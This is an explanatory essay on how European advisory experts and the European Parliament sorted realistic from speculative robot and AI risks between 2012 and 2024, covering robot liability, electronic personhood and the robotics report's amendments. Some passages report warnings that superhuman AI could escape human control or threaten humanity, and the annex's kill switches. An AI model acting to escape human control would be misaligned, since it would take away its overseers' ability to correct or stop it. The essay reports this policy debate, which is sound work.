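# How European advisory experts separated realistic from speculative risks of robots and AI, 2012 to 2024

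## European advisory bodies and what it means to call a risk speculative

The European Union began to discuss rules for robots in the early 2010s and adopted a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. In the years between, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and company representatives advised the EU's institutions on which dangers needed rules. Some dangers, such as a machine crushing a worker's hand, caused little dispute. For others, such as a machine more intelligent than its makers escaping their control, a common reply was that they belonged to science fiction, or that lawmakers could wait until the technology existed.

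In this debate, a speculative risk is a danger that a participant dismisses or postpones because they think the technology does not exist or nobody can foresee it. Calling a risk speculative is a judgement made by a particular person at a particular time, and two competent people could disagree in the same year about whether the same danger was speculative.

### How a worry becomes European law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law. Best (2020), in *The EU agenda and the right of initiative*, explains that this power was originally given to an independent body so that it would look after the general interest and offset the differences in size between member countries. The justification now also includes quality control, as the Commission is accountable for whether a law is necessary and consults widely before drafting it. Expert advice gets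 much of its influence from that consultation. A risk that the Commission leaves out can still be added by amendment, but someone then has to argue for changing a finished draft.

The directly elected European Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose legislation. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, such a request needs a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those voting. If the Commission submits no proposal, it must tell Parliament why. In a study of the Commission's replies, Parliament distinguishes these requests, which it calls legislative-initiative reports, from ordinary own-initiative reports, which do not rest on Article 225. Both lead to resolutions, but neither obliges the Commission to propose legislation.

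The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution was a request under Article 225 for the Commission to propose legislation, so nothing in it about dangerous robots could acquire legal force without a later Commission proposal. By Parliament's account, most of the legislative-initiative reports it had adopted since 2011 led to no appropriate proposal until 2019. In June 2022 its members voted by 420 to 117, with 35 abstentions, to demand the right to propose laws, at least in the fields where they already legislate alongside national governments. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs call for direct right of legislative initiative*, only a reform of the EU's institutions could give them that right.

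After the Commission publishes a proposal, Parliament and the Council, made up of national government ministers, each agree on their own amendments. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to produce the final text, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt. Numbered recitals at the start of the text give reasons and help judges interpret the rest, while the articles that follow create the duties. Because trilogues are closed, outsiders can compare the texts from before and after but often cannot tell why a clause was removed.

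### Who gave the advice

The five kinds of adviser that took part had no power to bind the institutions. They differed mainly in who had picked them and what they hoped to achieve.

Industry coordination projects are groups of companies and laboratories that the Commission pays to plan a field together. The robotics project, euRobotics, began in 2010 and later became a formal partnership between the industry and the Commission. Its members treated open legal and ethical questions largely as obstacles to a market, and in 2012 they suggested a green paper, a document the Commission uses to open a public discussion. Research consortia are teams, mostly from universities, that win an EU grant for a few years. The legal scholars in one consortium, RoboLaw, started from fundamental rights and published guidelines for regulators in 2014.

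Parliament's committees also commission studies from outside scholars. Parliament has its own science and technology panel, STOA, and tried out the panel's new foresight method on robots while preparing the robotics resolution.

The EU's standing advisory body on ethics is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The EU set up its predecessor in 1991 to advise on biotechnology, gave it its present name in 1997, and has since consulted it on nanotechnology, surveillance and AI. Frahm and Schiølin (2023) point out in *Toward an 'Ever Closer Union'* that European institutions can use the group's opinions to claim some control over a technology before any law on it exists, even though the opinions have no legal force and the EU formally leaves ethics to the member states.

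Ad hoc groups exist for a single task. The best known is the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in June 2018, and they wrote its 2019 ethics guidelines.

### Boundary work

When an advisory body calls a danger unrealistic, it makes a claim about machines and also presents its members as competent to tell real dangers from fantasies. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this activity "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had failed to find a feature that separates all science from everything else, he observed, yet curriculum planners, funders and journal editors distinguished the two every day, and he proposed studying how people do this. He defined boundary work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from activities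 they call non-science, typically in front of the public or politicians.

In his cases, the characteristics change with the opponent. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, praised science as factual and useful when his rival was the Church, and as pure and theoretical when his rivals were engineers. In Edinburgh, anatomists kept phrenologists, who read character from the bumps on a skull, out of lecture halls and learned societies, and insisted that only specialists could judge a scientific claim. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences facing government controls on scientific publication described university research as too basic to help the Soviet military much, but elsewhere in the same report told legislators that basic research contributes to technology.

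Gieryn saw people do boundary work when they want to expand into another profession's territory, shut out rivals, or protect their professional autonomy by placing the blame for bad consequences outside their own ranks. The third motive deserves particular attention in robotics, because someone who wants both public money and light regulation has reason to call machine autonomy imminent in one chapter of a report and remote in the next. Gieryn did not accuse the people he studied of bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, and they chose the description that suited the occasion. Similarly, a group that calls a risk speculative may be protecting an interest, but that is not evidence that it is wrong about the risk.

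Frahm and Schiølin build on the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science, who found expert committees deciding in one step what a new thing is and how the law should treat it. She calls such classification "ontological surgery". Her example is Britain's Warnock committee, which considered research on human embryos in the 1980s and drew a line at fourteen days of development, a point that had no special standing in biology or ethics. Embryos have almost no legal protection against experiments before that day and a good deal after it.

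Frahm and Schiølin find the same operation in the ethics group's 2018 statement on AI. The group reserved autonomy, in the ethical sense, for human beings and denied it to any artefact, however advanced. It then concluded that humans, not computers, should stay in control and bear the moral responsibility. The definition is defensible as moral philosophy, but it does not settle whether a machine could act in ways its owners neither ordered nor could stop. A reader who takes "autonomous" in the engineer's sense might think the group had ruled that out.

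### The objection to speculative ethics

The argument for leaving remote dangers alone owes much to a dispute over nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a way of reasoning he found on both sides of the debate about human enhancement. It starts with a legitimate conditional claim that if some technology became possible, a certain problem would follow. Then the "if" is dropped, and the problem is treated as needing attention now. His sharpest example is life extension. If we could ever abolish ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Without the "if", anyone who doubts the research today becomes complicit in killing. Another of his examples, which he traced to futurologists, moves from machines' growing agency to the need to change criminal codes so that machines can be held responsible. A decade later the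 European Parliament was debating a related idea in civil law.

Nordmann thought that conclusions resting on credulity do not deserve consideration, and that some of the questions are not even intelligible. His most influential point was that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to futures that are not credible have less left for developments already under way. He preferred to examine what is present while a technology is still emerging, such as the honesty of the promises and the choice of what to fund. He also had some sympathy for simply waiting, which in nanotechnology had eventually revealed a real problem, the toxicity of nanoparticles.

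Nordmann did not reject every statement about the future. In a footnote, he considers the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. He accepts that conditional because it leads people to ask whether the present trend will hold and whether anyone can stop it. His reasoning provides a usable test, which is to ask whether anyone can point to present conditions that would make the "if" come true, and the answer can change as the technology does.

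The attitude spread into European research. In 2009 DEEPEN, a project on nanotechnology, expressed it in the slogan "Move away from speculative debate!", which the philosopher Armin Grunwald quotes and disputes.

### The case for looking ahead

Critics answered that waiting makes a technology harder to control. They usually cite David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). De Pagter (2021), in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, recalls Collingridge's point that by the time people discover a technology's bad consequences, it is often so much a part of the economy and society that they can hardly control it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, sets out the other half of the dilemma: early on, when people have the most influence over the technology, nobody knows enough about the consequences to use that influence well. Nordmann's patience therefore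 avoids acting in ignorance but delays control.

Urueña agrees that anticipation has the faults Nordmann found when it claims to know what is coming. But people can also use anticipation to examine the futures that promoters already advertise, and to argue openly about how plausible and desirable those futures are. Urueña thinks Nordmann's criticisms make that exercise more necessary. Grunwald wants methods for grading pictures of the future by how rational they are. Cynthia Selin, another critic whom De Pagter cites, complains that Nordmann never specified which forms of speculation are unacceptable. De Pagter defends debate about the moral status of robots because it helps define what regulators are supposed to govern, but would avoid concerns "with no ground in engineering reality".

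After that concession, the two camps are fairly close. Both want some check on plausibility, but they still disagree about how strict it should be and who has to pass it. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, makes strictness depend on the stakes: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows Heather Douglas's examples of an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species.

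Price's principle puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever sets a catastrophic risk aside, while Nordmann puts the burden on whoever raises the risk. One objection to Price's principle is that any invented catastrophe, if large enough, could then block anything. Price calls this a reasonable point but replies that experts have given an AI disaster probabilities that are far from tiny. If Price is right about the burden of proof, the fact that a technology does not exist yet is a weak reason to leave a catastrophe out of a law, though it may still be a good reason to leave out a minor harm.

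The claim about scarce attention is partly testable, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of it. In three survey experiments in 2024, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits, or saw no headlines, as a control. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In one study, participants who saw catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger study that followed did not reproduce it. The public seems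 able to worry about both. A parliamentary committee with a few months for a file is in a different position because its hours are limited, and the experiments did not study people drafting laws.

### What can happen to a risk

A danger that advisers discuss can lead to a binding duty, meaning an article that requires or forbids something. It can also end up in non-binding wording, such as a recital, a footnote in guidelines or a call for more research, or drafters can remove it before the final text. The same danger may go through all of these in turn, so the comparison has to run from the text where it first appears to the latest text that deals with it.

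This is a rough measure, because a general duty to test a product for safety may cover a danger that no article names. Drafters also drop clauses for reasons unrelated to plausibility, for example because the EU lacks the power to legislate on the matter or because a government traded the clause away in negotiations. Removing a clause therefore counts as a judgement that the risk was speculative only if someone involved gave that reason.

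The cases, by date:

- 2012 and 2014: euRobotics suggests its green paper, and RoboLaw publishes its guidelines.
- 2016 and 2017: Parliament's legal affairs committee drafts a report on robots that mentions superhuman AI, and Parliament adopts its robotics resolution.
- 2016 to 2020: experts and politicians dispute electronic personhood, a proposed legal status under which an autonomous robot could itself be liable for damage.
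- 2019 onwards: a Commission expert group reports on who should pay when a learning machine causes harm, and proposals on liability follow.
- April 2019: the AI HLEG publishes its ethics guidelines.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 2021 to 2023: the Council, Parliament and the trilogue negotiators take up general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products.
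- 2024: the AI Act enters into force, with rules on systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of those models.
- Across the whole period: advisers and lawmakers return to weapons, jobs, energy use and physical robots.

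## The robotics industry's green paper of 2012 and the RoboLaw guidelines of 2014

At the end of 2012, nineteen engineers and lawyers working with euRobotics, the industry's coordination project, finished a *Suggestion for a green paper on legal issues in robotics*. Christophe Leroux was the first listed author. According to a short notice from the University of Würzburg, *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013), a research centre there helped develop the proposals. The group hoped the Commission would adopt the document as an official green paper. In September 2014 RoboLaw, a consortium of mostly legal scholars, presented its own guidelines to the European Parliament.

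Both groups wanted lawmakers to act soon, but they disagreed about which questions were serious. Leroux's group set privacy and dignity aside and seriously considered legal personhood for robots. RoboLaw's scholars started from privacy and dignity and dismissed a special law of robots as science fiction. Like Leroux's group, however, they did not dismiss legal personhood for robots.

### The substitution test

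Leroux and his colleague Roberto Labruto wrote a companion assessment of the ethical, legal and societal issues. They stated that euRobotics existed to favour European robotics and that the assessment was meant to deal with "worries about the consequences of introducing robots into society". The green paper likewise sought cooperation between lawyers and engineers to "avoid ethical, legal and societal issues becoming barriers". *Making autonomy in robotics and law*, by Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues, objects that this treats the social purposes robots ought to serve as obstacles.

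To decide which worries to examine, Leroux and Labruto replaced "robot" with "device" and "robotics" with "technology" in each one. They kept the worries that disappeared after this change, because these were specific to robots. They regarded the others as problems of technology in general and left them out of the rest of the analysis.

In the 2012 green paper, Leroux and Labruto set aside ethical problems that other technologies also raised. They went through assistive robots, security robots, toys, sex robots and exoskeletons in this way, and could always find a similar technology with the same ethical problem. An invented example is a care robot with cameras that follows an old man around his flat and records when he sleeps and bathes. Privacy would be set aside because a baby monitor or a security camera could do the same. If the robot lifted him out of bed like luggage, dignity would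 be set aside because a hoist could do that too. Equality would be set aside because many medical devices cost more than poor patients can pay. The question of who pays when the robot does something nobody programmed it to do would remain, because hoists do not act in unprogrammed ways.

The test has a reasonable basis, since data protection law applies to a camera whatever it is attached to, and a separate rule for robots might only duplicate it. *Ethical and societal issues in robotics*, a set of slides on EU-funded work, makes the same observation, noting that questions about responsibility, privacy and jobs are valid for any automated system. But a problem common to all automated systems can still be unsolved, and the slides call for engineers, philosophers, lawyers and citizens to look for answers together.

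The test also sorts problems by kind, regardless of degree. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of the research it funds, RoboLaw's researchers thought that owners of robots could usually comply with data protection law. They expected trouble with highly autonomous devices spread through everyday life, because it may be unclear on whose behalf such a device collects data, and a small one may have no good way of telling people nearby that it is doing so. Leroux and Labruto's test would discard that problem along with the one raised by the baby monitor.

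The test kept whatever only a robot could do, which in 2012 largely meant things robots could not yet do. So although it looked like a sober way to narrow the subject, it had the effect Nordmann complained of and drew attention to imagined machines at the expense of present ones. The group also had high expectations of future machines. In the conference paper *Robots, market and civil liability*, Santosuosso, Boscarato and colleagues (2012) expected the singularity, the point at which artificial systems match and overtake human abilities, within a few decades, and drew legal questions from it about market standards and safety requirements. All five, including Leroux and Labruto, were among the green paper's nineteen authors.

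### From product to person

The legal question that mattered most to industry was non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone with whom you have no contract, such as a passer-by whom a delivery robot knocks over. Under an EU directive of 1985, the producer of a defective product must pay for the damage it causes, even if the producer was not at fault. This rule suits a machine whose behaviour its maker has fixed. But a machine that learns from its surroundings may cause harm that its maker neither intended nor foresaw. The victim may then be unable to prove a defect, and the maker cannot estimate how much compensation it will owe, which discourages investors and insurers.

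*Making robotic autonomy through science, ethics and law?*, by Kjetil Rommetveit of the University of Bergen, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, describes a workshop in Utrecht in February 2014 where Rommetveit's team heard the industry's view. The representative of the new partnership between the robotics industry and the Commission said it aimed to make Europe the world leader. He listed non-contractual liability as an obstacle, along with protectionism and mismatched national laws.

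Leroux's group answered with a scale on which the law's treatment of a robot changes as the robot becomes more capable. The lowest level is a machine whose behaviour the producer has determined. It is a product, and the producer is liable for it. The next level is a robot that can move freely. If it leaves its owner's premises and hurts someone, the law could treat it as an animal and hold its keeper liable. The group cited an article on animals in what it called the European Civil Code, a set of model rules by academics that never became binding law.

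A robot that learns and makes decisions may behave in ways that neither its producer nor its programmer intended. The group compared such a robot to a child, again with a matching article. Parents or guardians are liable if they supervise a child badly, and the robot's owner would be liable for supervising the robot badly. A careful owner would therefore owe nothing, and the victim might get nothing. At the top of the scale, the robot itself would pay compensation as an electronic person. Leroux's group was thinking of company law. A company has no mind or body, but it can own assets, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, and the group described an electronic person as a similar "bundling of capacities, material and financial responsibilities".

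Each step shifts liability further from the producer, first to the keeper, then to the guardian and finally to the robot. This would appeal to an industry worried about unpredictable claims. The green paper also gave a more philosophical reason, that a strict separation of man and machine "is no longer acceptable" and that the law should see their actions as cooperation. It extended the idea to copyright and considered treating a robot as the author of what it produced.

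Rommetveit and colleagues report the reasoning of an unnamed lawyer at the Utrecht workshop who had helped to write the green paper. She thought the comparisons of robots with things, animals and children all failed, because nobody fully controls a machine that meets unpredictable events, and because the chain of people involved keeps growing, including modellers, producers, programmers, owners, users and even teachers. On this reasoning, the law might have to create electronic personhood, but she doubted that this was feasible or necessary.

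An ethicist at the same workshop disputed the premise. Drawing partly on the green paper, he defined autonomy as setting one's own goals. He argued that the machines roboticists build are not autonomous in this sense, because they carry out tasks with an independence that always derives from human planning. If he is right, the comparison with a child overstates the machine's autonomy, because children have goals of their own. The liability problem would remain, since a machine with no goals of its own can still move in a way nobody predicted and break someone's leg.

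### RoboLaw and the refusal to regulate "robots"

RoboLaw began in 2012 and cost about €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), an *Economist* article reposted on the robotics news site Robohub. The consortium published its guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them to Parliament's legal affairs committee two days later. Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, specialists in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote the accompanying paper at the committee's request. The paper appears in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues.

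Bertolini and Palmerini first asked whether "robot" identifies a category that a law could apply to. The word comes from a Czech play, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, and originally meant enslaved labour. Dictionaries describe a machine that looks human and walks or talks, which fits neither a robot vacuum cleaner nor a surgical robot. Autonomy does not define robots either, because humans control some robots directly and a cash dispenser also operates unattended and deals with people. Bertolini and Palmerini's own description was loose enough to include software with no body, and they said it should not be used to decide what any rule covers.

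From this they concluded that the EU should not write "the laws of robots" as a single code, and called speculation about one "a mere science fiction exercise". The phrase referred to such a code and not to the dangers of robots. Elsewhere in the same paper they told the committee that action was already necessary, even though some scenarios might seem to belong to a distant future. Their reasons were that products could arrive sooner than expected, that early choices are hard to undo, and that other countries were already legislating. South Korea's act promoting intelligent robots dated from 2008.

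Part of the consortium's confidence came from the view that existing law covers new machines. Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) argues that if somebody invented a time machine tomorrow, existing law would already regulate every aspect of it. On this view, the useful question is where the existing rules give bad results, and the answer will differ from one machine to another. After Parliament adopted its 2017 resolution, Bertolini repeated in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* that robotic applications have very little in common and that different classes of device need different rules.

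RoboLaw took one class of device at a time, asked how it affected people's fundamental rights, and only then looked for a rule. It drew these rights from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, and they included dignity, equality, privacy, health care, the rights of the elderly and the integration of people with disabilities. If a robot threatened one of these rights and careful design could not remove the threat, the responsible course was not to build it, and a ban or moratorium might support that decision. The law could favour robots that served these rights, for instance with more lenient liability rules.

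Leroux's scale ranked robots by autonomy and ability to learn, but these traits alone could not justify a new rule. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both run unattended, for example, but they don't need the same law.

The consortium worked through four applications.

Researchers in Tilburg found a distinct possibility that product liability would keep driverless cars off the market. A strict standard might be uncontroversial once the technology was mature, but before then it could impose large and uncertain costs on producers. Bertolini suggested requiring owners to buy insurance, or having victims' own insurers or a fund compensate them, and in either case exempting producers whose cars met detailed technical standards. The Tilburg team also argued that freedom, privacy, comfort and the pleasure of driving mattered alongside safety, and that a society might sometimes put them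 first.

Robotic prostheses show the liability problem clearly. A wearer uses an artificial hand everywhere, so the same fault may cause a dropped cup or, if the wearer is driving, a crash, and no producer can estimate the resulting liability in advance. Bertolini proposed a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on producers and possibly by the state, that would compensate injured people without requiring them to prove a defect. Users could then no longer sue the producer of a certified device. Bertolini could cite in support the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which commits the EU to promoting such aids.

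Patients usually have to prove that a surgeon was negligent, while a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defect, so patients injured in robotic surgery might sue the manufacturer even when the surgeon was to blame. Only a few companies worldwide made surgical robots, and Bertolini feared that such lawsuits would leave even fewer. He wanted patients to sue the surgeon or the hospital, which could then claim against the manufacturer, and to get the data the robot had recorded during the operation. The consortium also noticed that any doctor with access to a robot could use it without special training, and recommended a European certificate.

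Care robots were the least settled case. One EU project had built three that worked together. One fetched shopping from the street, one carried it through the building and one helped the person at home. RoboLaw considered the range of possible uses too wide for a detailed risk analysis. It recommended a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so that a court could reconstruct what the machine had sensed and chosen. Its concern was for victims, because the 1985 directive exempts producers from liability when nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, and unforeseeable behaviour might often qualify.

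Three of the four solutions reduce a producer's potential liability to injured people. Industry had been asking for this, but scholars who put human rights first supported it for a different reason. They thought these machines would help disabled and elderly people and should reach them. Bertolini defended the exemptions by arguing that liability law's two functions could be handled separately. Technical standards and a company's reputation would keep products safe, and insurance or a fund would compensate victims. He pointed to American aircraft makers, who had received an exemption without any rise in accidents. But his argument depends heavily on the standards, and he acknowledged that neither the international nor the European standards bodies had yet written any specifically for robotic prostheses.

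### The robot as a company

RoboLaw's researchers compared Italy, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan and China in their case studies, and found that robots did not have legal personality in any jurisdiction they examined. The law treated a robot as a tool for which a human was responsible. According to *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025), an article in the *BioLaw Journal*, the law still gives no special treatment to even the most advanced AI.

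The researchers thought legislators could change this, and their final report on CORDIS sets out the requirements. Companies have to be registered and own property. Registering robots would be fairly simple. Letting them own property would be harder, though lawyers could devise a way, and someone would have to represent the robot in court. A robot that buys its owner's food or bus tickets might also need the power to make contracts. Its software could include some of the conditions for a valid contract, but the researchers doubted that a machine could apply loose standards such as reasonableness.

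In the paper for Parliament, Bertolini took the idea further for care robots. The robot would have its own capital to pay for any harm it did. It might also charge for its services, with part of the fee going to the owner as a dividend and the rest covering damage. People could buy and sell shares in it. He insisted that this would be a policy choice, like the one legislators made for corporations, to shield the humans behind the robot while ensuring there was money for victims, and not a claim about what the robot is. He added that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

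Both texts include the idea of electronic personhood, borrowed from company law, but they differ on when a robot would receive it. Leroux's group placed the robot person at the top of a scale of machine abilities, which can suggest that a sufficiently capable robot has earned the status. For Bertolini, the robot's abilities were irrelevant, and even a simple machine could have the status if that was convenient. This distinction was easy to lose. When Bensoussan (2015) cited the green paper in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* ("What if robots received legal personality?"), he argued that advances in robotics and AI required a new legal category, neither human nor animal nor thing. The dispute that began in 2016 was largely about personhood justified in this way.

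### Who brought the future into lawmaking

Rommetveit's team used the contrast between the two texts in a larger study of European robotics. They collected more than 300 documents, mostly public, such as research agendas, grant applications and committee papers. They also held seven interviews and drew on the Utrecht workshop. They concluded that an industry-led vision of autonomous robots had brought speculation about the future into legal scholarship and then into Parliament.

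Rommetveit and colleagues give a plausible explanation of what pushed the law "towards the speculative". Industry drew up a roadmap towards robots that did not exist, listed 66 gaps in technology and knowledge that stood in the way, and asked lawyers and ethicists to remove the remaining obstacles. The lawyers depended on roboticists to know where research was heading, and often had appealing visions to work with instead of practical cases.

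The workshop provides limited evidence because it was small, with five roboticists, three ethicists and two lawyers besides the industry representative, and the report paraphrases them from notes. Documents show who wrote what and when, but they are much weaker evidence of why a member of Parliament adopted an idea. For example, the study credits the green paper with Parliament's later interest in when a work made by a computer counts as an "own intellectual creation", the usual test for copyright. But RoboLaw's final report also lists this test as a point lawyers needed to clarify, so Parliament could have found it there.

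RoboLaw's appearance before the committee is a good check on the main finding, because the speakers were publicly funded scholars who had rejected the idea of a general law for robots. Their paper still contained speculation, so industry was not its only channel. Bertolini and Palmerini opened with forecasts by the consultancy McKinsey that robots could be worth between $1.7 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year by 2025, and that between a quarter and a half of the population might have household robots. Bertolini told the committee that nothing could stop these technologies from spreading, and that if Europe hesitated it would end up with robots built to the values of countries like China or South Korea. Palmerini added a chapter on human enhancement, about devices that might one day give people abilities no human has had.

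Some of this had come from industry. RoboLaw presented its work as an answer to researchers and manufacturers who said they could not judge their legal risks, and at least one person, the robotics researcher Pericle Salvini, contributed to both projects. But the team's own material also points to politics. Rommetveit and colleagues wrote that political forces largely determined the vision of autonomous robots. At the workshop, one roboticist said European policymakers' belief that robots would solve the problem of ageing was a disaster and rested on wrong ideas of what robots can do. Another worried that people expected too much of robots, and admitted that researchers had to sell ideas because of how funding worked. The Commission had helped to fund both the industry's coordination project and RoboLaw. The speculation seems to have come from officials, companies and researchers together,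 since each had reasons to promise a great deal.

The study's finding still holds in that wider form, though RoboLaw did change what accompanied the promises. Committee members heard that they should judge each machine by its effect on people's rights, and that a ban was possible. The committee then set up a working group on robotics and AI, and the draft that followed in 2016 contained elements of both texts, including the electronic person.

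## How the European Parliament's robotics report lost its warning about superhuman AI

In January 2015 the legal affairs committee decided to set up a working group on robotics and AI, which also included members from the industry, internal market and employment committees. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes a report and negotiates its wording with the other political groups. She presented a draft on 31 May 2016. Most of the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) dealt with familiar matters such as liability, insurance, data protection and road tests, but one recital warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people had not prepared for this, they might lose the ability to control their own creation, and perhaps also to control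 their destiny and "to ensure the survival of the species".

In the report it finished in January 2017, the committee kept the prediction that AI could surpass human intelligence but moved it to "the long-term" and cut the warning about the danger.

### A warning without a request

Delvaux put the warning last in a series of five recitals about causes for concern, after jobs, physical safety, data protection and human dignity. None of the draft's 38 numbered paragraphs, where Parliament states its views and makes its requests, dealt with machines more intelligent than people. In paragraph 4, she asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to find out the technology's "real risks and opportunities". In paragraph 25, she asked the Commission for a law on the legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years.

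Going by the draft's dates, a danger a few decades away fell outside the law that Delvaux wanted. One clause in paragraph 25 linked the danger to the law by calling on the Commission to propose an update once it became possible to build robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016.

The draft also had an annex with a voluntary code for engineers and model licences for designers and users. Designers were to include "kill switches", and engineers were to make robots' actions reversible where possible, so that a user could undo the last step. These provisions reached the final report unchanged. They suit ordinary errors, such as a care robot picking up the wrong person's medicine, and probably nobody wrote them with superhuman AI in mind.

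The mismatch made sense because the file was about civil law, which mostly decides who compensates whom after something goes wrong. Compensation is of little use if humanity has lost control of its future, so someone could have taken the warning seriously and still thought it belonged in another document. Delvaux's draft made equally sweeping claims about the benefits, and a separate recital described "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term.

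### The advice Parliament had

In May 2016 STOA, Parliament's science and technology panel, produced the foresight study *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Cyber-physical systems are networks of computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. Delvaux's draft did not use the term, but the committee's final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), uses it repeatedly in passages on implants, energy grids and the definition of a robot. The report and the six other committees' opinions printed with it cite the study only once, in a footnote by the internal market committee. The footnote supports a forecast that digital technology might add €1.25 trillion in value to European manufacturing in 2025.

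The other piece of advice, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), was a direct commentary on the draft, written at the legal affairs committee's request. Nathalie Nevejans, a lawyer at the University of Artois in France, went through the text and said where she agreed. She completed the manuscript in October 2016, three months before the committee voted.

Nevejans thought that Western culture made people afraid of robots, and she worried that this fear could hold back the European robotics industry. In her view, Europeans had learned to expect artificial creatures to escape their makers, first from Greek and Hebrew tales, above all the legend of the Golem, and later from nineteenth- and twentieth-century fiction. In Japan, by contrast, the comic-book robot Astro Boy had given people a friendly picture of robots after the Second World War, and Shinto allowed that a robot, like everything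 else, has a soul.

This was why she objected to the term "smart robot", which Delvaux used throughout. Engineers use the term for modest abilities, and the international standard on robot vocabulary applies it to a factory arm that uses a camera to find and pick up an object, or a legged machine that can cross rough ground. Nevejans expected the public to imagine a thinking, almost human machine, which would frighten some people and leave others bitterly disappointed with the robots they bought. She recommended "autonomous robot" instead.

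Nevejans supported the warning about superhuman AI rather than dismissing it as another Golem story. She wrote that the object of fear was "no longer trapped in myths or fiction, but rooted in reality". She cited the warnings that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had given in 2014 and 2015, and the American computer scientist Bill Joy, who had predicted that robots far more capable than those in the draft would put humankind at risk of extinction. Joy had wanted research in dangerous fields to stop, but Nevejans preferred to identify those fields and regulate them, possibly through the European robotics agency that Delvaux proposed. She gave the example of robots that copy themselves, especially microscopic ones, which she thought might be hard to control and dangerous to people and the environment. She thought research on them should be under strict external control.

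Nevejans was equally severe about machine consciousness. Delvaux had written that "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics must apply to the people who design, produce and operate them. In Asimov's science fiction, the laws say that a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Nevejans considered them useless as law. She pointed out that Asimov had made them vague on purpose to get better plots, and that in the stories they bind robots, not engineers.

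She was more alarmed that the draft seemed "unperturbed" by the prospect of self-aware machines. She argued that conscious robots would have basic rights that people must respect. They would also, "by extension", become more powerful, faster and more intelligent than people, and natural selection might then destroy humanity. She wanted a principle stating that any research intended to make a robot conscious, or likely to do so indirectly, was potentially dangerous and needed strict regulation.

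The step marked "by extension" is weak, because a machine could outperform people at every task without being aware of anything, and a conscious machine could have little ability. Nevejans gave no evidence that any laboratory was close to building a conscious machine, so this part of her study comes close to the reasoning that Nordmann criticised, in which a claim about what would follow if something happened becomes a demand for action now. Her case on superhuman AI relied mainly on the standing of the people who had issued warnings, and Gates, Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers.

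The same study called legal personality for robots a fanciful idea from novels and cinema. Nevejans gave no general test for separating fiction from danger, but her rejection of robot personhood is compatible with her call for strict control of dangerous research. A law for the next decade does not need to treat robots as persons if they will still be tools, but controls on research have to be in place before the research succeeds. She also argued that personhood would itself do harm, and she wanted the research controls to protect humanity.

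### Who asked for the cuts

The committee's members had proposed changes by 26 October 2016. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1–132* (2016) lists the first batch and who proposed each change, which makes it possible to trace many of the differences between the two texts.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to control and perhaps survival | Possible in the long term |
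| Self-aware robots | Asimov's laws apply to designers, producers and operators until robots are self-aware, "if ever" | Self-awareness gone, Asimov's laws kept |
| Long-run benefits | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" | Gone |
| Faulty code and hacking | A recital on the danger to people | Recital gone; developers should build in security and accept liability |
| Research on risks | Short-term checks to find "real risks" | Research into possible long-term risks |
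| Human control | Kill switches and reversibility in the annex | The same, plus control "at all times" in paragraph 3 |
| Time horizon | 10 to 15 years, with a later update for more autonomous robots | 10 to 15 years, update clause gone |
| Stifling innovation | No warning | Warnings in four recitals |

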